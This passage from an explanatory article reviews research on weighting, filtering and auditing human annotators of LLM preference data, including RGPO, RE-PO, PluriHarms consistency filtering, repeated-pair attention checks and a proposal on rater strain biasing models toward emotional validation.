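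Huang and colleagues applied the procedure to language models in a preprint dated July 2026. Their method, RGPO, estimates a true preference for every pair and drops the pairs it classes as ties. It then weights each remaining pair by how strongly the reliable annotators agree. The weights all fall between 0.5 and 1, so a unanimous pair counts less than twice as much as an evenly split one. RGPO therefore intervenes mostly by choosing the labels and dropping ties.

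Huang and colleagues used two datasets. The first, MultiPref, has 10,461 pairs labelled by 227 real annotators with identifiers. The second has 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated everyone in the same position in the list of annotations as one person. Each of the six resulting "annotators" is a mix of people, so their reliability scores are weak evidence of any individual's reliability.

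They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with direct preference optimization (DPO) and two related methods, SimPO and IPO, all of which learn directly from comparisons. The baseline for each method used labels from a vote in which all annotators counted equally. AI judges then compared the trained models' answers with those of an older GPT-4 model on two benchmarks. These are some of the results on MultiPref, given as win rates, with the AlpacaEval 2 figures adjusted for length.

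| Policy | AlpacaEval 2, equal votes | AlpacaEval 2, RGPO | Arena-Hard, equal votes | Arena-Hard, RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DPO | 35.55 | 38.30 | 43.70 | 46.60 |
| Llama, SimPO | 60.45 | 63.29 | 36.10 | 37.60 |
| Qwen, DPO | 50.82 | 51.95 | 78.20 | 77.10 |
| Qwen, SimPO | 73.09 | 80.05 | 82.80 | 85.20 |

Across both datasets and all the measures, 32 of 36 results rose and four fell. Fifteen of the rises were statistically significant, and ten of those came from SimPO, which is sensitive to noisy labels. On the HelpSteer2 data, SimPO with equal votes cut Llama's unadjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 31.61% before training to 12.31%. With RGPO, the win rate was 25.60%, still lower than before training.

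It's less clear that the gains come from knowing which annotators are reliable. RGPO classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under equal voting, so it trained on fewer and less disputed pairs. Huang and colleagues checked this by removing the pairs annotators had said they were least confident about. For Llama with DPO, that raised the Arena-Hard result to 45.20%, about half of RGPO's gain, and helped less on AlpacaEval. A closer control would remove the most disputed pairs by a simple count of votes, without estimating anyone's reliability.

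Reliability scores averaged 0.646 on MultiPref. Most annotators below 0.4 had labelled very little, so their low scores reflect a lack of data more than poor work. The score also averages an annotator's accuracy over three cases: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. Someone who never declares a tie is wrong on every true tie and can't score above 0.67, however good their other judgments are.

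*RE-PO* describes a method that also works when each pair has one label, because it uses the policy being trained as the second opinion. If the policy gives an annotator's choice a probability $p$, and the annotator's current reliability is $\eta$, then the confidence in that label is

$$w=\frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta+(1-p)(1-\eta)} ,$$

and the annotator's new reliability is the average of $w$ over their labels. Training puts a weight of $w$ on the recorded choice and $1-w$ on its opposite, so a label with very low confidence is in effect reversed.

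On MultiPref's 227 annotators, this method raised the length-adjusted win rate of DPO from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama and from 28.8% to 31.8% for another small model, Mistral-7B. But it did about as well on data without annotator identifiers, where it treated every label as coming from the same person and gained 3.3 points for Llama and 7.0 for Mistral. Much of the benefit may therefore come from discounting surprising labels, whoever made them. The 7-point gain also depended on initially assuming that labels are 90% reliable. Starting from 99%, 75% or 55% gave gains of only 2.4 to 2.9 points.

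In a check with simulated annotators, the reliability estimates closely followed the true values. The researchers had made those annotators unreliable by adding noise to their labels, which is the kind of fault the method assumes. In the running example, the annotators instead differ consistently in taste, and reliability weighting makes A's dominance worse. The same updates, using a single probability that the long answer is better, start with that probability at the pooled 80% and everyone's reliability at 90%. They settle on 98% reliability for A and 38% for each of B to E. The long answer's probability rises to about 92%, and the confidence in a choice of the short answer by B falls to 5%.

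The example's data fit equally well with a reversed solution in which the short answer is better, B to E are 62% reliable and A is 2% reliable. Which solution the method reaches depends only on its starting point. The *RE-PO* paper acknowledges a version of this risk, that the method could fail if the initial model were badly misaligned, but reports no sign of it in its experiments. The example is also harsher than real data, where most pairs differ in more than length. If all five people prefer correct answers to wrong ones, pairs that differ in correctness would raise everyone's estimated reliability, and B to E would lose less influence.

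Neither study reports how well the new policies suited the annotators whose labels it discounted. An AI judge could rate the policies higher on general quality even if those annotators were less satisfied with them.

### Removing people

Vendors and developers routinely remove annotators for quality control. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), NVIDIA's researchers and their vendor dropped the work of annotators they considered untrusted or who often disagreed with others. For each sample, they kept only the three most similar of up to five judgments. In total, filtering excluded about half of the annotations. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706, where 1 is perfect, but as with HelpSteer3-Preference, part of that rise is an automatic result of removing judgments that disagreed.

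Selecting annotators for self-consistency seems fairer to minorities, since someone can hold unusual views consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues tried this on PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer each of 150 prompts, from 0 to 100. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, and the researchers kept only the theme labels on which all three agreed. For each person and theme with at least five rated prompts, they divided the variance of the person's ratings within the theme by the variance expected from the same number of that person's ratings chosen at random. A ratio well below 1 suggests that the person has a settled view of the theme.

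They then split the annotators at the median ratio, so the filter removes about half of them. To imitate a small annotation budget, they repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. The paper's main result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by more than 13 points.

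The details support somewhat smaller effects. The 13.19 points are the difference between the consistent and inconsistent halves. If both halves supplied equal numbers of ratings, removing the inconsistent half would move the overall average by about half that, or 6.6 points. The appendix reports that 17 of 150 verdicts (11%) flipped when the simulation used only consistent annotators, and 11 flipped when it used only inconsistent ones. Together that is 28, or 18.7%, which may be the source of the headline figure, but the paper doesn't explain the connection.

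Even the smaller effects matter, because they go in one direction. Consistent annotators judged prompts more harmful, with a correlation of −0.65 between a person's inconsistency and their average rating, so filtering for consistency also selects stricter people. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as bias from unstable judgments. They may be right, but strictness could also make people look consistent, because someone who rates nearly everything in a dangerous theme close to 100 has little room to vary within it.

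The ratios also had no natural cutoff, because they varied smoothly, without a separate cluster of bad annotators. Neither demographics nor psychological traits predicted them usefully. Most annotators were more consistent than their random baseline, so a median split removes many who had some settled views.

These results concern only labels, because Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model or a policy. They say it remains open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Changing 17 verdicts near the threshold might barely alter a policy's behaviour, or might alter it a lot on the topics those prompts represent.

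Whether removing annotators is legitimate depends on the purpose of annotation. Coyne argues that if annotators supply evidence on a difficult question, developers may prefer those with relevant expertise and even exclude people who lack it. That argument doesn't justify excluding people from a group whose preferences are being measured. Choosing annotators by influence scores still involves a judgment about whom it is legitimate to exclude, because the validation set already reflects one.

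### Measuring attention

Some methods try to measure annotators' effort separately from their taste. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that an annotator attends to each comparison with probability $\eta$ and otherwise flips a coin. The choices alone don't determine $\eta$. Annotator A, who picks the long answer 90% of the time, could always prefer long answers but pay attention to only 80% of comparisons. Annotator B, who picks it 40% of the time, could always prefer short answers but pay attention to only 20%.

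An expert could relabel a sample of the annotator's work, but this reveals little when the choices are close. If an attentive annotator and an expert each have a 65% chance of preferring the same answer, they agree 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% if the annotator guesses. Liu and colleagues use four real datasets to set how close the choices are, and calculate that for three of them even an ideal audit would need roughly 100 to 500 comparisons per person. They point out that a company able to pay experts for that much checking could have hired them to annotate instead.

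Their alternative is to show people some pairs twice. If an attentive person still answers at random on a fraction $\delta$ of the repeats, then

$$P(\text{same answer twice})=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\eta\,(1-\delta) .$$

Agreement now ranges from 50% for guessing to 100% for full attention when $\delta$ is zero, which makes each repeated pair much more informative. The two explanations of B also predict different agreement rates. A person who attends a fifth of the time would repeat their choice on about 60% of pairs, while an attentive person with a settled view of each pair would do so on nearly all of them.

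The advantage depends on people having settled views. "65% prefer this answer" can mean that 65% of people firmly prefer it, or that each person would pick it 65% of the time. In the second case, an attentive person agrees with their own earlier choice only 54.5% of the time, the same rate as with the expert, and so looks inattentive. Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent ratings in PRISM, including one participant's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same reply to "Hello" on different occasions. Conversely, someone who always clicks the first answer passes the check perfectly unless the repeated question swaps the order of the answers.

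Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. They estimate that a 5% repetition rate would add $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project. Twenty repeats give only a rough estimate of how often someone is attentive. For an annotator who is attentive 80% of the time, the standard error is about 13 percentage points, which is precise enough to identify someone who mostly guesses but not to set finely graded weights.

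Liu and colleagues propose basing annotators' pay on the results. In their model, as more comparisons are checked, pay that rises steadily with the measured score approaches the ideal result faster than a single bonus for passing a threshold. Their comparison uses modelled annotators, so it doesn't show how real people would respond or whether the resulting policy would be any better.

### Shifts within one person

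All of these methods give each person a single weight or score. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a proposal from September 2026, considers what happens if the same person's judgments change with working conditions. It hypothesizes that annotators under sustained strain, for instance from reading about abuse or suicide, come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation.

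If a fraction $f$ of the comparisons comes from people in that state, and the state raises the chance of choosing the validating answer by $\delta$ (not the $\delta$ above), the pooled win rate rises by $f\delta$. With the paper's illustrative values of 20% and 15 points, the win rate rises by 3 points. Starting from an even split, this produces a reward gap of 0.12. With $\beta=0.5$, a policy that was equally likely to give either answer before training would, after ideal training, give the validating one 56% of the time.

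Reweighting annotators can't correct a shift they all share. Annotators who work for the same vendor on the same material might change together and still agree with one another. A Dawid–Skene estimate would then treat the shifted preference as the truth and give the lowest scores to anyone unaffected. Shared conditions also reduce independent information. If 1,000 annotators work in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of the same cluster, they provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators.

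The proposed audit looks for drift in annotators' choices over time. With identifiers and timestamps, a developer could test whether an annotator's preference for validating answers rises during a session, or as more of their recent prompts are distressing. New instructions, a new model version or a change in topic could also cause drift, so the analysis has to account for them. If choices are stable after these adjustments, the hypothesis loses support.

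Outsiders without such records could study the trained models. The plan is to give each model 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral topics and the boundary between emotional support and a safety refusal. Researchers would measure features such as how early the validation comes and how much practical advice accompanies it. A planned pilot would compare three training stages of one open model, Tulu 3 8B. It would test whether the measurements are reliable, but it couldn't show that annotators' working conditions caused any difference between the stages.

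The proposal contains no data from annotators, and most of the public evidence of strain it cites comes from content moderation, not from people comparing answers. A developer could test the hypothesis more directly by showing the same person some pairs of answers at the start of a long shift and again at the end. If the hypothesis is right, the person's choices would move towards validation, whereas random wavering would change them in both directions.
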